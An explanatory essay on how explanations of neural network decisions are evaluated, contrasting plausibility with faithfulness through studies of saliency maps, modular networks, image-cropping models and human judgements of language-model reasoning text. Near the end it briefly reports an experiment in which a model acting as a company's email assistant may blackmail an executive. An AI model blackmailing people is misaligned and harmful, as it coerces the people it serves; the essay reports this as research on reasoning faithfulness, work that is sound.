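# Asking people to explain neural network decisions, and why their explanations can mislead

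## What an explanation of a network's decision has to get right

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply, through a very large number of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the rules for those calculations from examples, so even the people who built a network often cannot say why it gave a particular output. An explanation is an account, in pictures or words, of why the network gave that output.

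Human-in-the-loop evaluation checks an explanation by showing it to people and collecting their ratings, choices or predictions. But people tend to approve of an explanation that matches how they would have decided themselves, and the network may have reached the same label in a different way. Kate Saenko, a computer scientist at Boston University, encountered this problem in a 2018 experiment that relied on human judges, and followed it with an experiment that used none.

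### From input to output

A digital photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel. The basic unit of the network, the artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

For example, a neuron with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −3, and a constant of 0.1 computes the sum 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. A common choice for f keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.5. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". During training, a program compares these scores with the right answer for each example and adjusts all the weights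 slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight and every intermediate number. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that someone with this complete description still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that people understand things they can state compactly. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. A network that sorts everyday photographs cannot be summarized this way. Researchers had trouble compressing one below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that someone might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

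In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives a stricter test of the same thing, which he calls simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large networks fail this test, but Lipton notes that a big enough decision tree or list of rules fails too, so a model's size matters as much as whether it is a neural network.

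A complete list of a network's operations would be exact but useless to a reader. Any explanation a person can understand leaves out nearly all of them, so we need to check whether it keeps the ones that mattered to the decision.

### What people are shown instead

Most methods start by replacing the question with an easier one. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes how "why this output for this input?" becomes "how much did each part of the input contribute?", which is answered with a positive or negative score for each part.

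When the input is an image, those scores make a saliency map, a picture that shows how much each part of the image counted towards the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example. A widely used image classifier, given a photograph of several sheep, assigned some probability to "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the training pictures had contained few black sheep. This map would show someone repairing the classifier where to begin.

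A single map explains little about how a network performs a task with several stages. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) uses questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether there are any spheres to the left of a small gray block. Answering takes at least three stages: find the block, look to its left, and decide whether a sphere is there. For such tasks, researchers display a trace, a sequence of the network's intermediate steps. Here each step shows the type of operation with the highest weight, the question words that counted most, and the image region the step picked out. The trace has the advantage of using numbers from the network's own calculation, but it shows only some of them.

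The third thing people see is text. Sometimes a separate program writes a sentence or two about a decision after the network has made it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also write out steps, known as reasoning text, before they give an answer. Text is the easiest of the three to follow, but also the easiest to produce without any connection to the calculation it describes. Lipton classes both saliency maps and verbal explanations as "post-hoc" interpretation, which may convey something useful without showing how the model works. He puts people's accounts of their own decisions in the same class.

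### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.) Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate program that writes the explanations. Its makers train it on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce similar ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the network's calculation.

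Saenko gives an opposite example in Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*. Suppose most of the kitchen photographs in a training set include a woman, and the network has learned to output "woman" whenever a photograph contains a kitchen. A faithful saliency map for "woman" would then mark the cooker and the cupboards. A person shown that map would call it a terrible explanation because it should mark the woman. Saenko says the person would be wrong. The map correctly explains a network that decides differently from a person.

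If a second method marked the woman's face and shoulders, people would prefer it, even though it would hide the fact that the network also writes "woman" under a photograph of a man cooking dinner. They would be confusing the quality of the network's evidence with the accuracy of the explanation. An explanation that correctly reports bad evidence will look bad to them, and it will look worse as the evidence gets worse.

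The kitchen network is made up, but *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns, Saenko and colleagues, 2018) studied a real case. Programs that write captions for photographs were choosing between "man" and "woman" partly from the surroundings, and they exaggerated imbalances in their training data. The researchers changed the training so that a program would give the two words equal probability when the evidence of gender in the picture was hidden. An explanation that marked the person, and not the surroundings, would give nobody a reason to look for that remedy.

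Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a program's estimate of whether a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. If it merely sounds right, the judge has acted on a false account of how the program reached its estimate, with legal consequences for the defendant.

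Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so every method will fail on some inputs, and a critic can always use one of them to declare the method unfaithful. They think repeating such refutations achieves little. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given network and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems right, but it makes the work harder, because measuring how faithful a method is takes more than finding one bad case.

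### The missing correct explanation

The natural way to evaluate explanations would be to compare each one with the correct explanation. Saenko calls the correct explanation the gold standard, and says the problem is how to get it. A network that labels a picture "dog" might depend on ears, eyes and a tail, or it might have learned that all white objects are dogs. Saenko thinks asking a person does not help, because the person will probably just guess how he or she would have recognised the dog. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the network well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not have needed the explanation.

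Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so agreement between them can't be relied on to show whether an explanation is right. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, trained a network to predict diabetes from medical measurements and ran four well-known methods on a single positive prediction. Two of the methods disagreed about whether the patient's body mass index had counted for or against diabetes.

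Researchers have often judged explanations against human markings. Somebody draws a box around the object in each photograph, and an explanation scores well if it falls inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may label a picture "car" partly because of the road, or recognise cows by the grass, and an explanation that correctly highlights the road then loses marks. Rawal and colleagues similarly object that a fixed answer for each picture stays the same when the network changes, so it cannot describe how the network decides.

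Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "ground truth", researchers' usual term for the correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two meanings: what makes the label true, which in the kitchen photograph is the woman, and what influences the network's output, which is the kitchen. The boxes that people draw record the first, although a faithful explanation has to identify the second.

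There are artificial settings in which researchers can get at the second, or near it.

- *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which concerns a family of saliency-map methods, calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" on real photographs, because it depends on whatever the network happened to learn. The study therefore uses circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes carry no information about the right label, so it is reasonable to assume that a network which names the shapes correctly depends on the shapes.
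- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of scoring methods, describes a firmer procedure for text. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training examples, confirm that the trained network really uses it as a shortcut, and then check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top.
- Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did without a trained network. They simulated both the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch of each line graph determined the label, and could make explanations that overlapped with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

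The first of these assumes that a network with high accuracy on artificial data depends on the intended features, but Baer and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not prove this. The second checks the assumption, but only for the shortcut that the researchers planted. In the third, the correct explanation is certain because the researchers wrote it, but no network is involved. Approaches that give more certainty about the correct explanation seem to be further removed from the networks that people want explained.

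### Ways of testing an explanation

Researchers have no correct answer to compare an explanation with, so they test explanations indirectly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted these tests into three kinds, and later writers still use its names for them.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it for that and see whether the explanations lead to better diagnoses or help catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, and they take up experts' time.

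Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. They can be lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. With an abstract task, the researcher can also control the difficulty or ask a general question, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have very little time.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, rather than people, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. The formula might, for instance, score short explanations higher than long ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the formula tracks something people benefit from, but researchers have generally not waited for such experiments. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most evaluations of scoring methods are functionally grounded, and tests in real applications remain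 rare. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, of which one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotes as evidence.

Ranking the three by realism, with doctors at the top, does not work for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of measuring faithfulness because they think it measures plausibility, whatever the researcher intended. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that explanations exist for people to use, and that abstract scores do not show whether anybody can use them. The two positions are compatible as long as a study is clear about which property it measures, but many studies are not.

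Within these kinds, a handful of tests recur.

In a rating, people score an explanation on a scale. Hu and colleagues, for example, asked people how clear each displayed reasoning process was, with four options from "unclear" to "clear".

In a forced choice, people see two explanations and must pick the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as a way to quantify a basic check of whether an explanation looks right. Like a rating, it measures what people find convincing.

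In forward prediction, people receive an explanation and an input and predict what the network will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a common variant, they predict only whether the network will be right. Researchers score the predictions objectively and compare the result with the chance level, the score that random guessing would reach. In the variant, the chance level is 50 per cent when half of the network's outputs are right.

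Forward prediction does not avoid the problem of taste. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would predict the network's errors very well, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the network reached its output.

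An intervention tests the network directly by changing or removing one part of the input, the text or the network itself and checking whether the output changes. For the photograph of the kitchen, this means covering the cupboards and the cooker, leaving the woman in view, and running the network again. If the score for "woman" drops sharply, the kitchen mattered, whatever a human judge thinks of the map that marked it. However, the covered photograph is unusual, so some of the change may come from the covering.

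## The 2018 experiment: showing people a network's steps

By 2018, several research groups had built networks that work through a question in separate stages, and some called these networks interpretable because a person can look at the stages. Hu and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested this claim with people. They built such a network and showed traces of its stages to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers rated how clear the traces were and, in a separate test, predicted whether the network had answered correctly.

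### How the network answers a question

The Stack Neural Module Network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The scenes come from CLEVR, a public collection of 100,000 pictures with ten questions each. The network contains several modules, which are small networks that each have one kind of operation to learn. Four of them matter here:

- Find marks the parts of the picture that match certain words.
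- Transform starts from a marked part and marks another part related to it, such as the area to its left.
- Filter keeps a mark only where the picture also matches some further words.
- Answer produces the answer from whatever is still marked.

The marks form an attention map, a grid of numbers laid over the picture, with high numbers in the areas the module has selected. The network's layout controller takes the question as input and selects which module to use at each step and which words to give it.

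For the question about spheres to the left of a small gray block, Hu and colleagues print a trace with five steps. Find uses the words "small gray block" to produce a map whose values should be high on the block. Transform uses the word "left" to turn this into a map of the area to the left of the block. Two Filter steps then narrow the map to spheres, and Answer outputs "yes". Each module puts its map on a stack, a memory from which the next module takes the most recent item.

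Filter works by running Find again and taking the smaller of two numbers in every cell of the grid:

filtered map = minimum(previous map, Find map for the new words)

A cell that scores 0.9 for "left of the block" and 0.1 for "sphere" gets 0.1, the minimum of the two. If the second Filter step uses the same words as the first, it changes nothing, because the minimum stays the same. So even this example seems to include a step that a person would leave out.

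At each step, the controller runs every module and takes a weighted average of their results, with weights that add up to one, rather than choosing a single module. This lets a training procedure improve the weights by small adjustments. The trace shows only the module with the highest weight, but the trained network put over 98 per cent of the weight on a single module on average. When Hu and colleagues forced the network to use only its top module at each step, its accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.0 per cent. The trace is therefore a fairly good record of which modules the network mainly used.

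The displayed steps are a limited record of what the network did. The controller reads the question but not the picture, so for a given question the order of the modules would be the same for any picture. Only the maps can reflect what is in the picture. The displayed words are also incomplete. The network encodes each word together with the words around it, so a module that appears to receive only "block" may also receive some information about "left" and "spheres".

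### Expert layouts

An expert layout is the sequence of modules that a person considers right for a question. Expert-layout supervision trains the controller to match this sequence, while also training the whole network to answer correctly.

Earlier modular networks depended on expert layouts. One by some of the same researchers scored 83.7 per cent on CLEVR with the layouts and 69.0 per cent without them, and another group's network failed to learn at all without them. The Stack network's score fell much less, from 96.5 to 93.0 per cent. Expert layouts made almost no difference to its results on two collections of questions about real photographs.

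The supervision covers only the names and order of the modules, not which object Find should mark. A network trained this way will display a sequence a person would have chosen, whatever its modules have learned to do.

### The two tests and their results

Hu and colleagues compared both versions of their network with MAC, a more accurate network from another group. MAC also works in steps, each with an attention map and a set of highlighted words. But it uses the same unit at every step, so the steps have no names such as "find" or "filter".

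In the clarity test, workers saw 200 traces from each network, along with the network's final answer. They rated how well they could understand the steps: clear (4), mostly clear (3), somewhat unclear (2) or unclear (1).

For the failure-prediction test, the researchers collected 100 examples that each network had answered correctly and 100 it had answered wrongly. They hid the answer and asked whether the network had succeeded, so guessing would be right about half the time. They paid 50 cents per example in both tests.

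| Network | Mean clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions | 95% interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% (109 of 200) | 47.6% to 61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack network, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% (125 of 200) | 55.8% to 69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (113 of 200) | 49.6% to 63.4% | 98.9% |

The intervals follow from the number of examples. If p is the share of correct predictions and n is 200, the standard error is

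√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For 62.5 per cent, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points and the margin is 6.7, which agrees with the published figure. The formula treats the 200 predictions as independent. If a few workers made many of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

Only the Stack network without expert layouts has an interval wholly above 50 per cent, but this does not show that people predicted it better than the others. It leads the version with expert layouts by 8 points and MAC by 6, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The 95 per cent interval for the 8-point lead runs from about −2 to 18. The researchers would have needed nearly 600 examples per network to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 8-point difference.

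The clarity scores have no published margin of error, but a scale from 1 to 4 limits how far ratings can spread. Ratings with a mean of m can have a variance of at most (4 − m)(m − 1). Even with that much spread, both Stack networks scored more than six standard errors above MAC, so workers did find their traces clearer. The reason is less certain. MAC always took 12 steps, more than the Stack network used on average, and its steps had no names, so people might prefer any trace that is shorter and has labels. The gap between the two Stack networks, 3.47 against 3.33, is too small to interpret without knowing the spread.

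In the table, the clearest trace was also the least useful for prediction, but the study does not establish that the traces differed in either clarity or usefulness for prediction. The pattern is worth testing in a larger experiment because, if it held, it would be a striking case of plausibility without faithfulness.

Hu and colleagues were less cautious in their abstract, where they wrote that users could understand their network better than other leading models and better predict when it would succeed or fail. The ratings support the claim that people found the network clearer, but the prediction results do not establish that people could foresee its successes and failures better than MAC's. The abstract of the 2021 journal version again calls the network "more interpretable to human evaluators". XAITK's *Multi-step salience with neural modular networks*, an entry in a collection of explanation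 software, lists slightly lower accuracy as the network's only limitation and does not mention the tests with people.

### What the press account changed

Each trace in the study came from one network's run on one question, and a worker either rated the trace or predicted whether the network's answer was right. Boston University's article about the research opens by describing this task incorrectly. It says people looked at dozens of pictures of steps the computer may have taken and had to "identify its most likely path".

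To test whether people can identify the path a network took, researchers would need to offer several candidate paths and know which one was correct. A good score would then show that people can recognise the network's process. Hu and colleagues did not know which path the network had taken, and correctly predicting that a network will fail is much weaker evidence that people can recognise its process.

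Later, the same article describes the prediction task more accurately, but it confuses the two tests and wrongly implies that the people who rated clarity had not seen the network's answer. Seeing the answer could have affected their ratings, since steps that end in a correct answer may look more sensible than the same steps without one. The article also describes *RISE*, which used a program as the judge, as a response to human bias in the first experiment, although Saenko's group presented *RISE* a week before the Stack paper.

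The Daily Free Press, Boston University's student newspaper, described the task correctly but overstated the conclusion. It reported that the researchers took participants who beat chance to understand the system's decision-making process. Hu and colleagues had proposed only that such participants understand something about the process, and even this weaker claim needs examining.

### Predicting failure by checking the steps

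Suppose a worker reads the question about the gray block and sees that the Find map covers a blue cylinder. The worker predicts that the network will fail, and is probably right. The worker can make this prediction just by knowing how a person would answer the question, without any idea of how the network answers it.

This strategy will beat chance whenever steps that look wrong tend to go with wrong answers, and it could account for all of the 62.5 per cent. A worker could also ignore the trace and predict failure for long or awkward questions. Hu and colleagues compared predictions with chance and across networks, but not with predictions by people who saw only the question and picture. Controlled prediction studies can make that comparison.

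Hu and colleagues suspected that people did worse with expert layouts because the network "may output an 'intuitive' layout by mimicking the training data" without solving the problem that way. The network without expert layouts had none to copy, so its choice of modules might depend more on getting the answer right.

The guess must mean that the modules did something other than what their names suggest. It can't be about which modules ran, because the network with expert layouts put over 99.99 per cent of the weight on the modules it displayed.

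Another possible explanation is the step-checking strategy. Expert layouts train the network to display the expected sequence for every question, even those it gets wrong, so a worker who looks for odd sequences finds fewer of them and has only the maps left to check. Both explanations predict the same drop in accuracy, and it isn't certain that accuracy dropped.

Examples with sound steps but a wrong answer, or the reverse, would help to separate understanding from step-checking. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), which concerns models that reason about pictures in text, points out that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that do not fit the picture, or a wrong answer through steps that do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the model had examined the relevant part of the picture. If a prediction test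 drew equally from all four groups, people who only checked for sensible-looking steps would score 50 per cent. Anyone who did better would have to be using other information.

The even split between successes and failures also makes the result look more useful than it would be in practice. The Stack network without expert layouts is wrong about 7 times in 100. Suppose a user could recognise 62.5 per cent of its failures and 62.5 per cent of its successes. Out of 100 answers, this user would flag about 39 as wrong, but only about 4 of those would actually be wrong.

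### Do the modules do what their names suggest?

Researchers can examine the modules without asking people to make predictions. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) compared what each module marked with what it was supposed to mark. They built their own modular networks and did not test the Stack network.

In one task, a network is given two photographs and a sentence and has to output whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", it should find the dogs and count them, filter out the ones that aren't black, count again, and compare the two numbers. In one example, a basic version of the network correctly output "false", but its Find module had missed one of the dogs because it was doing some of the filtering meant for the Filter module. Someone reading the network's steps would think it had overlooked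 a dog and would probably expect a wrong answer.

To measure how often such things happen, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The researchers then calculated two shares for each module. Precision is the share of the module's selected boxes that matched the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. They combined these into a single score:

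F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means complete agreement. The best possible average here was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes that another program had proposed.

The most accurate of the modular networks got 71.2 per cent of its answers right and had an average F₁ of 0.11. The researchers gave it the correct sequence of modules for every sentence, which is stronger help than the expert layouts of 2018. So a network can run exactly the steps a person would choose, and get most answers right, while those steps do almost nothing a person would expect. This makes Hu and colleagues' guess about "intuitive" layouts more believable, but it does not show that the guess was true of their network.

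Subramanian and colleagues traced part of the problem to the counting module. It received features of the picture as well as the marks from earlier modules, so it could do their work itself. In one example, Find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counting module still produced the correct number, three. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler module that could not use the picture's features, F₁ rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 69.6 per cent. The Answer module in the Stack network also receives features of the picture, weighted by the last map, so it too may have been able to do some of the earlier modules' work.

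The encoding of words caused another problem. A Find module that was supposed to select llamas selected none, presumably because its encoding of "llamas" also included the word "eating" from the rest of the sentence, and none of the llamas was eating. The module selected the llamas when the surrounding words were blanked out. The Stack network also encodes words in context, but by a different method.

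The best combination was blanking out the surrounding words and first training Find and Filter on examples with known objects. This raised F₁ to 0.47, with 68.7 per cent of answers right. Agreement was still uneven, with Find scoring 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

Better agreement did not reliably make the networks better at new kinds of problem. On longer or differently built sentences about photographs, the network with the lowest agreement tended to do best. But in an experiment on questions about written passages, training the modules towards their intended outputs raised the score on new kinds of question from 32.3 to 78.3. An accurate trace may be worth having even if the network doesn't improve.

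I think we can call this measure faithfulness if we mean only that each module did what the trace displays. The experts' boxes record what a person expects each module to mark, so the previous section's complaint about human markings seems to apply here too. But when a trace displays "find dogs", we can use the boxes to check whether the module marked the dogs at that step. We can't use them to check whether later modules used the result, because a network could mark every dog perfectly and not use the marks afterward.

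Other work has found the same mixture of success and failure. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a modular network that outlines objects in pictures. Its makers could see what any earlier step had picked out by attaching the last module to it. Most modules did their intended jobs, but one had become a preparatory step for another. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) trained modules to produce the expected intermediate outputs. The training at first passed on correct outputs, then relied more and more on the modules' own. Correct outputs were not available for every module. Such training should make a trace look more like a person's reasoning, but it does not show whether the answer depends on the trace.

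### Newer systems that display their steps

In more recent systems, a language model often replaces the layout controller. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) surveys systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT, in which a model writes a short program that calls separate tools for analysing pictures. Anyone can read the program that the computer runs. The survey points out that a valid program can still pass irrelevant evidence through plausible steps. If the tool for finding dogs returns a box around a cushion, the later steps will count the cushion as a dog, even though they work correctly.

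Other models crop a picture and zoom in on part of it while they reason, a method that OpenAI's o3 made popular. The crops form a trace that is easy to follow, but *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) notes that a close-up is useful as evidence only if the model uses it. If a model is asked the colour of a distant sign, zooms in on the sign and answers "red", those steps look like a complete explanation even if the model didn't use the close-up.

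*CodeV* (2025) measures something close to this. It counts how many of a model's correctly answered questions had at least one crop that showed the object in question, as judged by another AI model, GPT-4o. This catches correct answers that followed irrelevant crops. Like the experts' boxes, though, it checks whether the right thing appeared in the trace, not whether it affected the answer.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested the difference by replacing each crop a model selected with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. A random crop looks more like an ordinary one than a blank or noisy image would, so the change is less likely to disrupt the model just by being unusual.

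They tried this on six models. One of them, DeepEyes, answered 83.3 per cent of questions correctly on V*, a test of fine visual detail. It scored the same when it was not allowed to crop, and 83.8 per cent with random crops. The model still had the whole image, which was apparently enough. Another model, Thyme, also scored about the same with random crops as with real ones.

Three of the others did much worse. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 30.4 per cent on the same test, partly because the model often detected that the crop did not match its request and kept making requests until it reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its normal level.

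To avoid this complication, they also measured the effect of a single crop. They compared the probability a model gave to the correct option with the probability it gave to the strongest wrong one, and called the difference the probability gap. They recorded the gap before a crop, after the real crop and after a random one. The contribution of the picture's content is then

(gap after real crop − gap before) − (gap after random crop − gap before)

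For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so the crop's content contributed only 0.053. Most of the improvement occurred even when the crop showed the wrong place. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the crop showing the right part of the picture. A person shown a well-aimed close-up from each model could not tell from the pictures alone which model had used it.

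## Asking people which step in a model's reasoning caused the next

In 2025, Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg tested whether people could tell, by reading the reasoning text of two language models, which sentences had influenced which others. The researchers had first used an intervention to work out those influences. Goldberg and Jacovi had argued in 2020 that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness; the 2025 study tested human judgement itself. The 2018 experiment had not asked anyone to identify the path a network took, despite what the press account said.

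### How the researchers made the questions

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it takes in everything written so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Earlier sentences are therefore inputs to later ones, and a researcher can delete one to see what the model writes instead. This gives a definition of a cause:

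step c causes step t if deleting c, with all else kept, changes the meaning of t

The researchers applied it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two publicly available models, on 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions.

1. The model solved a problem, and another language model split its reasoning text into sentences.
2. The researchers picked a target sentence from the first 20, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again.
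3. A language model scored the new sentence from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the original in meaning and in its role in the solution.
4. They did the same for other earlier sentences, to learn which deletions changed the target.

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same beginning can lead to different continuations. The researchers removed this randomness by always taking the most probable token, and they ran everything on the same hardware, so any change in the target came from the deletion.

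Each participant saw the problem, the reasoning text up to the target, and four earlier sentences to choose from. Deleting one of the four had changed the target, and deleting any of the other three had made no significant difference. As a hint, the page showed the beginning of the sentence the model wrote in place of the target when the crucial sentence was deleted.

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. A person would multiply 3 by 3 by 60 to get 540 metres. The correct answer to the participants' question was "let me break this down step by step", which contains none of those numbers. It was correct because removing that sentence changed the target's meaning, while removing any of the other three left the meaning roughly the same.

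In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, Qwen calculated Charleston's sheep as 4 times 20. People most often chose an earlier sentence giving Charleston's ratio to Seattle as the cause. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", because without that sentence the model wrote about how Charleston's number would help to find Toulouse's instead.

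In hindsight, it makes sense that the popular choice was wrong, because Qwen had stated the ratio twice and deleting the first mention left the second in place. But deleting Qwen's mention of the number 20 did change what it wrote next, even though the model could still read that number in the problem.

### What people chose

Four of the 84 participants failed the attention checks. The other 80 answered 50 questions each and got 29.0 per cent right on average, where guessing would have given 25. Scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. The median time on a question was 44 seconds, which suggests that people were trying. Participants who already knew about reasoning text did no better than those who didn't, scoring 29 per cent against 30.

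On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of the participants chose the same sentence. This shared choice was right on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40 per cent. (The abstract gives 42 per cent, which is impossible with 25 questions.) If the shared choices were unrelated to the correct answers, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that 10 or more would be right. So readers' agreement about what led to a step is weak evidence that they have found its cause.

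At least half of the participants got each of those ten questions right, so the average on the other 40 was at most 24 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

People scored 37.8 per cent on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9 per cent on text from Qwen. A score below chance suggests that people were probably using a rule that led them away from the correct answers, rather than guessing.

Because of how the researchers built the questions, people can get the answer wrong by following the natural rule of choosing the sentence whose content the target uses. If a model has stated a fact twice, or can work it out again, deleting one mention changes nothing, and that sentence may become an attractive wrong option. In a problem about renovating a house, Qwen's target was "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most participants who agreed on an answer chose an earlier sentence which said that a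 100 per cent increase would double the value. Deleting it had made no significant difference, presumably because Qwen could supply the point again. The correct answer was the sentence saying that repairs had raised the value by 150 per cent.

The below-chance score depends heavily on which questions the researchers included, though. The standard error across the 80 participants is only 0.8 points, but about half of the 50 questions came from Qwen, so each of those counts for about 4 points. Replacing one question that nobody answered correctly with one that everybody did would bring the Qwen score up to chance. The choice of questions may also explain some of the 17-point gap between the models, because people answered different questions about each one.

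Fifty questions from 15 arithmetic problems cannot support the researchers' claims that the failure is universal and that the gap between people and models is fundamental. The questions don't show how well people follow a model's reasoning about a medical case, or through a text several hundred sentences long. They also don't show whether people could pick out the sentences that determined the final answer, since every question was about the cause of a single intermediate sentence.

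### What deleting a sentence reveals

DeepSeek-R1 was working out the price of 16 glasses, some of them discounted. It reached a total of $64 and wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on a cause chose the sentence where the model worked out the discounted price. The actual cause was the first sentence of the text, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went on to state the total cost instead.

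"Okay, let's see" is hard to accept as the model's reason for doubting its total. The deletion shows that the model would have written something else at that point, but it might still have made the same check a sentence later, and its answer might have been the same either way.

Removing the randomness makes this worse in one respect. If the model gives a probability of 51 per cent to starting its next sentence with "Wait" and 49 per cent to "Therefore", a deletion that shifts two points from "Wait" to "Therefore" reverses their order and changes the whole sentence. Another deletion might have a far larger effect, reducing "Wait" from 95 to 55 per cent, yet leave the sentence the same. The test would count the first deleted sentence as crucial and the second as irrelevant, and would mark a participant wrong for sensing that the second had more influence.

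The shortened text may also be unusual for the model. The reasoning texts printed in the appendix all begin with "Okay", so these models would rarely write a text without that opening. As with covering part of the kitchen photograph, some of the change may come from the strangeness of the edited input.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of an inserted sentence changes its effect. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant may blackmail an executive. They tried to discourage the blackmail by adding sentences to the model's reasoning that expressed, for instance, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they had written themselves or taken from other reasoning texts changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some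 stopped the blackmail completely. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text immediately around them, compared with 11 per cent of the model's own.

In that experiment, unnatural text made sentences look less influential than they were. Editing text can also make a step look more influential than it is. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports that editing the text of a reasoning step flipped a model's answer in 88.2 per cent of 873 cases. A matched test, which changed the network's internal numbers for the step without changing its words, produced a rate 11.4 percentage points lower. The gap was 20.2 points on the easiest problems, which needed two linked facts, and 6.6 points on those that needed six. Neither study deleted sentences, so neither study measured the error in the test by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg. Still,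 their results make it risky to treat that test's answer key as an accurate record of which sentences influenced which.

### Letting the model write a replacement

Resampling avoids some of these problems. The researcher cuts the text just before a sentence and lets the model continue many times, with its usual randomness, so the model writes the replacement itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations this way for each sentence, and another 100 that kept the original sentence. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. Then they compared the final answers in the two groups:

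importance of S = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

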